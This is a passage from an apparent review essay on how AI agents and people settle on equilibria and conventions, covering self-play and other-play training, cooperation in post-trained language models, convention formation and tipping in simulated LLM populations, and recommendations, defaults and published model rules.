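This method can also lead to an equilibrium that self-play misses. In a stag hunt on a grid, self-play alone never led agents to hunt stag together. Agents that also trained on a moderate number of recorded moves by stag hunters often learned to hunt stag, though Lerer and Peysakhovich had to use different payoffs to train those hunters. An agent that learned from hare hunters would presumably hunt hare, so a developer that fits a model to people's habits may preserve the bad ones too.

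In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) reduced the number of complete examples to two or three by adding a collection of actions without the situations that prompted them. Similarly, a visitor to England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver is reacting to.

More recent work applies the idea to real driving data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on about 60 years of simulated driving and 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Among replayed human drivers, it caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios, compared with 2.1% for an agent trained by self-play alone. An agent that mainly imitated people caused collisions in 1.6%, even though it had learned from 52 days of recordings. However, adding the human data also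 raised the share of scenarios in which the agent left the road, from 0.6% to 1.4%.

The replayed drivers could not react to the agent. In real traffic, people might learn to give way to an aggressive car, and its habit of going first could then become the convention. The replays test whether an agent fits existing habits, but not which habits would develop as people adapted to it.

### Conventions that a stranger could guess

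*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method for developers who have no recordings of the partners their agent will meet. In its simplest example, two players who can't communicate win a prize if they choose the same lever out of ten. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies that train together can settle on any of the nine, but a stranger can't know which. Two strangers do better with the 0.9 lever, for the same reason that team reasoners choose the box worth 9 over the three worth 10.

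In other-play, each copy trains with its own random relabelling of the game's interchangeable parts. A copy that learns "choose the third lever" fails, because its partner's third lever is a different one. "Choose the lever with the 0.9 reward" still works, so both copies learn that rule.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. One type of self-play bot scored 24 with its training partner but 2.5 with bots from other training runs, because each pair had developed its own code. A hint that meant "discard your first card" to one bot meant "play your second card" to another. Other-play, which shuffled the card colours, raised the score with unfamiliar bots to 15.3. For a better version of the self-play bot, it raised that score from 17.7 to 22.1.

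Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play bot scored about 21 with separately trained bots of the same design, so in this small test its results with other bots were a poor guide to its results with people.

Other-play also discards the labels that people use to coordinate. It treats "heads" and "tails" as interchangeable, so an other-play agent would match a person only half the time, however strongly people favour heads. Hu and colleagues intended it for players with no shared background. A developer whose users have a shared background could do better by using that background.

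Language models already have such a background. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. The models could test each program only against itself. The table shows average scores over six layouts of Overcooked V2, a two-player cooking game in which mistakes can make the score negative. An "unfamiliar partner" is one that the same method or model produced in a separate run.

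| Method | With its own partner | With an unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Separate runs of one model may agree partly because they share focal points. But Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. Some programs formed conventions during play, which was difficult with earlier methods.

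In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs played better than bots from earlier methods. Agents trained through self-play guided by these programs also did better than the other agents tested when paired with bots trained on records of human games. All of these partners were bots, though, and the board game club's results are a reason to wait for tests with people.

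Such tests exist for other methods. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played a cooperative game online for four minutes with each of three agents. Teams scored highest with the agent that inferred its partner's strategy and adapted to it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents exposed to a wide range of imperfect partners during training also worked well with people. These results show that training can make an agent a better partner for people. They are weaker evidence about equilibrium selection, because a high team score can come from skill as well as from a shared convention.

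### What ordinary post-training does

In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had not trained them for these games. They compared seven open model families at three stages of training, 21 models in all. The first stage is the base model, which has had only its initial training on text. The second adds supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, and the third adds training on preferences or rewards.

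Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round each time and showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. Six of the games had a cooperative option and an uncooperative one. On average across those six, the longer history reduced cooperation by these amounts:

| Stage | Fall in cooperation | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
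| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | 10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and the further difference of about 3 points could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a longer record includes older defections. A model that responds to them by defecting adds another defection to the record, and its partner may then defect too.

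Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found evidence for this explanation in an earlier study of seven other models. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw eighty. When the researchers replaced the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the record's content mattered, not only its length.

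A fall in cooperation does not always mean a worse outcome. One of the six games in *CoopShift* is the volunteer's dilemma, in which all three players benefit if at least one volunteers, but each volunteer bears a cost. Base models volunteered 70% to 81% of the time when they saw forty rounds, so more than one player often volunteered when one was enough. In a single round, each of the game's pure equilibria has exactly one volunteer.

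The Assurance game is the closest of the seven to a stag hunt. Three players each choose between a sure 3 points and a joint project. The project pays more than 3 to each player who joins, but only if enough players do so. In half of the versions two players are enough, and in the other half all three must join. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria, even in a single round. With forty rounds visible, the models joined at these rates:

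| Payoff if the project succeeds | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.20 | 87% | 81% | 85% |
| 3.60 | 86% | 78% | 80% |
| 3.30 | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| 3.15 | 87% | 75% | 76% |

Post-training lowered these rates much less than it lowered cooperation in most of the other games. Its effect on how models responded to a longer history varied by stage. Supervised fine-tuning made that response more favourable to joining than the base model's, while models at the last stage lost more cooperation as the history grew than models at either earlier stage.

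Some base models chose the cooperative option almost every time in nearly every game. The base models' high cooperation rates hardly changed with the payoff, so they probably don't reflect better judgement. Post-trained models joined less often when success paid less, as risk dominance would suggest. If all three players must join, joining is worthwhile only if a player is at least 71% sure that both others will join when success pays 4.20, and 95% sure when it pays 3.15.

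The averages also combine families that responded very differently to post-training, which reduced joining in five families and raised it in the other two. In InternLM2, joining rose from 41% in the base model to 80% at the last stage. After supervised fine-tuning, Nemotron joined 52% of the time when the payoff for success was 3.60, with little variation between runs. A model that nearly always joined when two players were enough, and hardly ever when all three were needed, would have a similar average. It would select a different equilibrium in each version of the game, but the average joining rate would not show this.

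### Side effects and deliberate training

Later training can reverse some of these effects. *CoopShift* followed Nemotron through four more training stages, the first of which rewarded the model for obeying explicit instructions about its answers. This stage raised cooperation from 39% to 53% across five games, with forty rounds visible. A developer could therefore change how its agents treat each other while trying to improve something else.

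Testing single decisions may not reveal such a change. In the public goods game, models at the last training stage contributed 9 percentage points more often than models after supervised fine-tuning when they made a single choice, but about 1 point less often in repeated play. These are averages, and results varied a lot between model families, but in the volunteer's dilemma the comparison moved in the same direction in all seven families.

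Developers can also deliberately train language models for strategic play, but teaching a model to respond well is not enough to select an equilibrium. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, describe training a model by asking it what to do if the other player has chosen a particular action and rewarding the right answer. In a stag hunt, the right answer is always to match the other player, so a model can learn to do this perfectly without learning which option to choose when the other player's choice is unknown.

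*The Memory Curse* reports a larger effect from training on a style of reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning from a public goods game, selecting passages that considered long-term consequences. When the model could see eighty past rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points in four games, three of which were not in the training data. The researchers did not select passages by the choice they led to, but 98% of the selected passages ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

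All these language models played copies of themselves. Those in *CoopShift* had at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were far weaker than today's leading systems. The experiments show that training can change how often models cooperate and which equilibrium they approach, but they don't establish whether current leading models respond to history in the same way, or whether people playing with them would reach the same equilibrium.

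### Exploiting a trained cooperator

An agent that copes well with copies of itself may do badly with a partner that wants to take advantage of it. Suppose an agent plays Skyrms's one-shot prisoner's dilemma and weighs both players' payoffs equally. It values mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 2, and an outcome where only one player cooperates at 2.5, so it prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does. A selfish partner that knows this will defect and get 4, leaving the agent with 1.

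The same agent is harder to exploit in Skyrms's stag hunt, where nobody does better by abandoning a partner who hunts stag. But if its partner never learns to hunt stag, an agent that always does so gets nothing in every round, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that selfish training works better in this case.

A prosocial agent can also lose out when the players prefer different equilibria. In the football and ballet game that GPT-4 played, matching gave one player a payoff of 10 and the other 7. An agent that weights both players' payoffs equally values either match at 8.5, so it goes along with whichever event it expects its partner to choose. A partner that always insists on its favourite event therefore gets 10 every time, while the agent, or the user it represents, gets 7.

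People may well look for such opportunities. Many Americans did with a trusting AI in Karpus and colleagues' experiment, and students did with Wang and colleagues' "cooperative" agents.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest considering agents that cooperate conditionally in games where a partner could exploit them. Over ten rounds of Skyrms's dilemma, a partner who always defects earns 40 points against an agent that always cooperates, more than the 30 they would earn by cooperating. Against an agent that plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move, the defector earns only 22. The agent earns 19, compared with the 10 it would earn by always cooperating.

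If two agents that copy each other's last move are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. An agent that sometimes forgives a defection can escape this cycle, but a partner can exploit it a little more than it could exploit an agent that always copies. Developers can detect the cycle by having an agent play copies of itself, but they need partners that defect on purpose to measure the exploitation.

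## Simulated populations of language models

An agent in a population has to coordinate with many partners, most of which it has not played before, rather than with a single copy of itself. Researchers use the naming game to study how a population reaches a convention. In each round, two randomly chosen players name the same object without knowing the other's choice. Both gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Players remember only their own last few rounds and can't see what the whole population is doing. Every name works equally well if everyone uses it, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours any of them.

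Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play this game. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents chose from ten letters, listed in a new random order each time. Both agents gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds and didn't mention a population. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group, yet with each of the four models, the population settled on a single letter.

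When there were only two letters to choose from, an agent that had played one round nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. These habits alone can't produce a convention, because two mismatched partners who both switch just trade letters. The population can settle on one letter only because later choices depend on several remembered rounds.

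### Biases that single agents don't show

A bias can also enter in those later choices. When Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M with no history, it picked M 51% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After two mismatches, however, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. All 40 populations of this model settled on M. A developer testing single agents without a history would have found no preference.

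The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be due to chance.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggested that the agents might simply be reproducing research described in their training data. They showed the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and correctly identified repeating the same choice as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would converge.

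In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models had described a game with one partner. In a population, if agents stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would end up using different letters. Knowing that conventions usually form also wouldn't be enough for an agent to work out which letter should win.

Simulated agents can form conventions more easily if the set-up shows them all the possible names in the same order. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, initially gave every agent the same ten names in the same order, and conventions seemed to form with little negotiation. When each agent got its own order, seven of eight models still formed conventions but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer formed them reliably. This effect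 can't explain the earlier result from Flint Ashery and colleagues, because they had already shuffled their lists.

### Why size matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger populations without running a model for every choice. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words given each possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words.

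Interaction between agents could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create a preference where there was none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi favoured "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

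Larger populations were more predictable. As the number of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of populations that chose "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 100%. A few chance early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight preference can determine the result. If each agent independently chooses a word 52% of the time, that word wins a majority about 58% of the time among 25 agents and almost always among 10,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

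*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that even when every large population chooses the same word, the other word is sometimes a stable equilibrium too, though populations that start without a history never reach it. In those cases, a developer could start the agents on the other word and they would keep using it.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome similarly depended on the starting point when agents chose between two opinions. Each agent saw all the others' current opinions and received no reward for agreeing. Its chance of choosing opinion A closely followed ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]), where m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, β measures conformity and h measures the model's own bias towards A.

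Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent chooses A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of them hold B. A large group that starts with 90% holding B therefore moves to about 96% holding B and stays there, even though its members lean towards A. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values of β and h that allow a group to get stuck like this. The agents earned nothing for agreeing, so this is evidence about conformity rather than equilibria created by payoffs.

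### Overturning a convention

Once a population has settled on a name as its convention, a committed group can try to replace it by always using another. If all players knew how common each name was, they would keep the old one until about half the population used the new one. But players see only the names their own partners use, so some meet several committed players by chance and switch early. Everyone else then encounters the new name more often.

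Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured this critical mass among people. They placed 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30, and each group had to agree on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began promoting a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others switched. In one comparison, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome. The largest group of confederates to fail made up 21% of its population.

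Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on models, with Q and M as the only names. These are the smallest committed groups that overturned each convention:

| Model | Population | To replace the favoured letter, M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

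The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure, so Q wasn't a stable convention for them. At the other extreme, the group needed to change the convention was two thirds of the population, which is a majority.

The experiments in the table defined success differently, so their results don't show that some models are easier to tip than people and others harder. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the uncommitted people switched, while Flint Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent rounds to end in a match. In one of the successful human groups, only 72% of the uncommitted people switched. If confederates made up 25% of such a group and the people who didn't switch kept using the old name, 79% of the group would use the new name and random pairs would match about 67% of the time, too rarely to pass the test used for the models.

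The models also had shorter memories than people, which makes a convention easier to overturn, other things being equal. Centola and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2018) estimate that people's choices reflected about their last 12 rounds. The models had access to only their last five, or three for Llama 3. If 25% of a population is committed to a new name and everyone else still uses the old one, a player who uses whichever name most remembered partners used has about a 1.4% chance of choosing the new name with a 12-round memory, and 10% with a five-round memory.

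The models often favoured one of the letters, so other things weren't equal. The human confederates promoted names such as "Mary" that had often become conventions in earlier experiments, and participants could type any name. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, a committed group of less than 10% could replace the old name when everyone valued the new one twice as much. They stress that 25% isn't a universal figure.

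A measured critical mass also depends on how long the researchers wait. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents rather than language models, and let committed agents move around a network. In most settings, even a small committed group eventually converted everyone, though this could take too long to matter, as it can when change depends on rare mistakes.

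### Different challengers need different numbers

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (September 2026) measured the critical mass for every pairing of eight emotion words in populations of four models. In DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", but replacing "joy" with "sadness" took more than 63%. Replacing "joy" with "anger" took only 21%. "Trust" gave way to "anticipation" without any committed agents, but no committed group of any size could replace "anticipation" with "trust".

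The thresholds also varied between models, and they changed with population size until the population was large enough for them to settle. No single number therefore describes how secure a convention is.

A convention that withstands a direct challenge may still be overturned in stages, or after a new option becomes available. Such indirect routes were uncommon in these experiments, but a developer who tests only direct challenges could overestimate how secure a population is. Flint and colleagues add that defenders could use the same knowledge to move agents away from a harmful convention.

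### When one model fills a population

Suppose delivery agents for thousands of firms have to agree on a format for orders. Two formats work equally well, but one belongs to a company that charges for its use. If most of the agents run on one model with a slight bias towards the paid format, that format could become the standard and earn the company fees, although neither the model's developer nor any user had chosen it.

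The developer could look for such leanings by simulating populations of about the size it expects, some starting on each format and others with no history. It would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model, because a new version could make an existing convention easier to overturn.

Real delivery agents might also behave differently from the simulated ones. They could look up a published standard, ask their users or search years of past orders, whereas the simulated agents had only a prompt with their score and a memory of three to five rounds. Each population contained copies of a single model, and most of the models were small or old by current standards. Because agents scored the same whichever name they agreed on, the experiments can't show whether a committed group could move agents from a safe equilibrium to a better but riskier one, as in the stag hunt. *Network topology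 shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) relaxes another assumption, that any agent is equally likely to meet any other.

### Mixed groups of people and models

None of these simulated populations included people, who may not adopt a model's conventions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models developed shared ways of describing things, but that mixed pairs did not. A prompt that made the model's messages about as short as a person's didn't solve the problem, even though people then couldn't reliably tell that they were talking to an AI.

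Larger groups gave a more varied picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, with random partners. After each round, both partners saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The table shows how similar the descriptions were by the last round:

| Share of AI agents | Average similarity |
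|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, but a larger share seemed to hinder agreement until agents were the clear majority. The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so two competing styles may have survived at intermediate shares. The samples were small, with only three agents in the 12.5% condition, and the exact shares at which the pattern changes are uncertain and depend on the model. When a smaller version of the same model made up a third of the participants, similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the larger version.

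Groups with 12.5% and 75% agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. With 12.5% agents, 80% of expressions compared the shape to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75% agents, only 5% did, and people had largely adopted the agents' way of describing shapes as triangles and squares. People at first resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI, but gave in as those descriptions became more common. Chen and colleagues argue that newcomers would find the agents' style harder to learn, so a group can agree strongly on a convention that serves people less well.

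Prompts changed how much influence the agents had. When agents made up a third of the participants, telling them to keep their own wording reduced agreement by about 10% and more than doubled a measure of their influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording. Telling them to adopt more of their partners' wording reduced that measure by 43%, with no significant change in agreement. A developer that wants people to keep their own conventions could first try telling agents to adopt more of their partners' wording.

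## Recommendations, defaults and published rules

A developer can shift a population's behavior by adding agents that never change their choice, or by recommending a choice to everyone. Like Schelling's department store sign, a recommendation works only if people expect each other to follow it.

### Signals worth following

*(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes two drivers who approach a junction from different roads and can't see each other. Each would rather go than wait if the other waits, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. The driver with the green light knows that the other has a red one, so she does best to go if he obeys it. He does best to wait if she goes, so neither needs the threat of a fine to follow the light.

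A traffic light creates a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device or person outside the game randomly picks a combination of choices, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring an instruction while the others follow theirs.

Some signals do better than a traffic light. The payoffs below come from Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, who used a game called Chicken that fits the two drivers:

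| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Wait | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

With a traffic light, each driver earns 6 on average. Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability and privately tells each driver what to do: only the first driver goes, only the second goes, or both wait. A driver told to go knows that the other was told to wait, so she gets 9 by going and 7 by waiting. A driver told to wait doesn't know what the other was told. Waiting gives her 3 or 7, an average of 5, while going gives her 0 or 9, an average of 4.5. Both therefore follow their instructions, and each earns 6.33 on average. The instructions must be private because a driver who knew that both had been told to wait would go.

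The mediator can't tell both drivers to wait much more often than this. If it told both to wait 80% of the time and only one to go the rest of the time, each would earn 6.8 if both obeyed. But a driver told to wait would then be 89% sure that the other was waiting too. She would expect 8 from going and about 6.6 from waiting, so she would go.

### When people follow recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich gave private recommendations to 192 people, who played this game with a new partner each round. Everyone knew how often each combination of recommendations would come up. The fourth column below shows how often choices would match the recommendations if players ignored them and went 40% of the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium.

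| Recommended combinations | Correlated equilibrium? | Average payoff if all obey | Match by coincidence | Actually followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goes, one waits | Yes | 6.0 | 50% | 67% |
| One goes (2/3), both wait (1/3) | Yes | 6.33 | 53% | 73% |
| One goes (80%), both go (20%) | Yes | 4.8 | 48% | 54% |
| One goes (20%), both wait (80%) | No | 6.8 | 58% | 60% |

People mostly ignored the recommendations in the last row, although they would all have gained if everyone had obeyed. They also paid little attention to those in the third row, which are self-enforcing in theory but lead to poor payoffs. A recommendation seems to need to be self-enforcing and to lead to good payoffs. Even the successful ones had modest effects, and people's earnings did not differ significantly between the four kinds.

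An earlier experiment, reported in *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), had a similar result. An arbiter publicly told pairs of players which equilibrium to play. When the arbiter recommended the payoff-dominant equilibrium, 98% of pairs reached it, according to *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011). But *On the Origin of Convention* (Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues, 1995) reports that players did not think the arbiter's word was reason enough to accept an equilibrium that was worse for both or treated equal players unequally.

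The arbiter in that game recommended the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which was also the least risky, so players already had good reason to choose it. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports a harder test, a stag hunt in which the safe option was risk-dominant. Most pairs failed to reach the better equilibrium without a recommendation, but over 90% reached it with one.

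Larger groups are harder to persuade. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit had 210 students play a version of van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game. Some groups received a sheet recommending the highest effort and knew that everyone had the same sheet. In others, an experimenter also read it aloud. The recommendation solved the coordination problem in groups that stayed together, but only when the experimenter read it aloud. When group members changed every round, neither version worked, and only a bonus for success did.

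Reading the sheet aloud added no information about the game, but a student who only has the sheet may wonder whether the others have read it, or whether they think she has. In a pair she has only one other person to wonder about, and in the stag hunt reading the sheet aloud made no difference. In a larger group, one person who missed the message or didn't trust it is enough to ruin the result. Emailing a recommendation to every user is roughly like handing out the sheet without reading it aloud.

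### Law as a focal point

Most economists explain obedience to the law by its penalties, and most psychologists by its legitimacy. McAdams, in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, adds that a law can also work by shaping what people expect of each other, like a bystander who directs traffic when the lights fail. Drivers follow the bystander's signals because they expect other drivers to do the same. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* calls these expectations self-fulfilling.

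The theory covers disputes as well as traffic. Suppose two strangers disagree about whether one of them may smoke. Each wants to get their way, but both would rather give in than have a shouting match. If there is a no-smoking rule, both expect the non-smoker to insist and the smoker to back down, even if nobody is there to enforce it. The rule doesn't have this effect if one of them would rather fight than give in, because the game then has only one equilibrium.

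McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tried this with 95 undergraduates playing a hawk-dove game, another name for Chicken. A Hawk who met a Dove got $2 and the Dove got nothing. Two Doves got $1 each, and two Hawks lost $1 each. Before each round, some groups saw a message telling one player in each pair to be the Hawk and the other the Dove. These are the shares of choices that matched the message:

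| Source of the message | Choices that matched |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| A spinner, spun in front of everyone | 65% |
| A leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| A leader chosen by a quiz on politics | 76% |

Even an obviously random spinner had an effect. The quiz winners had significantly more influence than the spinner, but not more than the leaders chosen by lot. (The experimenters secretly scripted the leaders' messages, so the leaders did not give better advice.)

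This coordination left players told to be Doves worse off. If both players followed the message 76% of the time and chose independently, the player named as Hawk would earn about $1.16 a round and the other about $0.12, compared with about $0.50 each without a message. The experiment reassigned the favoured role at random, so everyone could gain over time. A rule that always favours landlords over tenants, or sellers over buyers, could leave the tenants or buyers worse off than having no rule.

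The messages also affected what players thought was fair. Players rated playing Dove as reasonably fair whatever the message, but Hawk as fair only when the message called for it. Anyone who can issue such messages may therefore be able to make an unequal outcome feel legitimate.

In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu extended the theory by treating police officers and judges as players too. A new law does not by itself compel them either. They enforce it if they expect others to penalise or look down on them for not doing so. On this view, even a law with heavy penalties works by directing everyone to one equilibrium among several. Unlike a legislature, a developer can train one of the players to follow the rule.

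### Defaults

A default can affect behaviour through inertia, even if no one considers what others will do. If everyone knows about the default, it can also change what they expect of each other.

Suppose an app asks users whether to commit to a joint project with the payoffs of Skyrms's stag hunt. Normally 60% would commit, which is below the 75% needed to make committing worthwhile. The developer then makes committing the default, and half of the users who would have declined keep it. Now 80% commit, and the average payoff from committing is 3.2, compared with 3 for declining. If users know about the default and can predict its effect, the remaining 20% have a reason to commit too.

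If the developer instead tries the default on a random tenth of its users, only 62% of all users commit. Committing then yields 2.48 on average, so users who committed because of the default would have been better off declining. Such a small trial would make the default look harmful, even though all users would benefit if everyone received it.

A default might affect how much people give in a public goods game, even though it doesn't remove the temptation to give less than others. In *Nudge for (the Public) Good* (2015), Fosgaard and Piovesan filled in people's decision screens in advance, either with the choices of someone who never gives or with those of someone who matches what others give. Most people changed the numbers, but their choices still leaned towards the defaults. Those who had seen the never-give default also gave less in a later repeated game that had no default. Laziness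 alone is unlikely to explain this, since they had to make new choices in the later game.

### Published rules for AI models

Several developers publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so a user can predict which one a model will follow when two conflict. Under Anthropic's constitution, its model Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. Under Microsoft's draft code of September 2026, a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

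Such rules could make it safer to rely on a model. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter gets nothing if her partner quits without warning. If her partner always warns her in time to catch a hare instead, she gets 3. She then does at least as well by setting out after the stag as by hunting hares, however unlikely her partner is to stay.

A published rule works only if the user knows about it, and few people read long policy documents. A short notice at the start of a shared task would reach more people. When one person works with a single trained model, it may be enough for that person to know the rule, since the model will follow it anyway. If several people share a project with an agent, each also needs to know that the others know the rule.

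Users must also believe that the model will follow the rule. Duffy and Feltovich describe an experiment by Cason and Sharma in which people playing Chicken followed about 80% of recommendations. The rate was typically higher when their partner was a computer program that always followed its own recommendations. Independent testing could help a developer give users the same confidence in its model.

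Finally, people need to see conduct that matches the rule. When the recommendations in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment weren't a correlated equilibrium, people followed them 60% of the time overall but only 51% in the last five rounds. People can't yet compare Microsoft's rules with the conduct of models trained on them. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training.

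The closest evidence on stated rules comes from *Playing Against the Machine*. People cooperated much more after a chat in which the model often stated how it would respond to defection. But they heard this from the model itself, in a conversation that could also have built trust in other ways, so the result doesn't show what a published document would do. A direct test would have everyone play the same model, show its published rules to only some of them, and compare the two groups' first choices and the choices they eventually settle on.

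### When one provider advises many players

An AI provider can also give recommendations privately, to millions of people who then deal with each other. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers as the players. Each provider tells its clients what to do and tries to maximise their total payoff. In the model, clients meet at random, don't know who advises the other side, and always follow their provider's advice.

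If every provider serves only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are the same as without providers. They change when one provider advises people on both sides. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, a provider that advises 90% of people on each side tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. A rival with the other 10% tells its clients to defect. In Shaki and colleagues' example, where all payoffs are losses, the large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small provider's clients lose 0.4. A client of the large provider could also cut their loss to 0.4 by ignoring the advice, so the result depends heavily on clients following it.

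The assumption that people follow advice is safer in the stag hunt. With Skyrms's payoffs, a provider that advises more than three quarters of people would recommend Stag even if its rivals recommended Hare. Its clients would have good reason to follow the advice, since they would meet another of its clients more than three quarters of the time. But two providers that each advise half the population would face a stag hunt themselves. If both recommend Hare, neither gains by switching alone, because its clients would get 2 on average from Stag instead of 3 from Hare.

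A provider's size can be an advantage when people only need to match. Shaki and colleagues consider groups of three in which the members who choose the majority option share a prize. If two providers with 90% and 10% of clients recommend different options, a client of the large provider is in the majority 99% of the time, and a client of the small one 19% of the time. People therefore have a reason to join the larger provider, and as more of them do, its recommendations are even more likely to become the convention.

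Shaki and colleagues proved that, as in other repeated games, many more outcomes become possible when patient providers meet repeatedly. These include cooperation between all their clients, but also arrangements that hurt people outside the game, as pricing recommendations might. The theory doesn't predict which outcome the providers would choose.

### Who chooses the equilibrium

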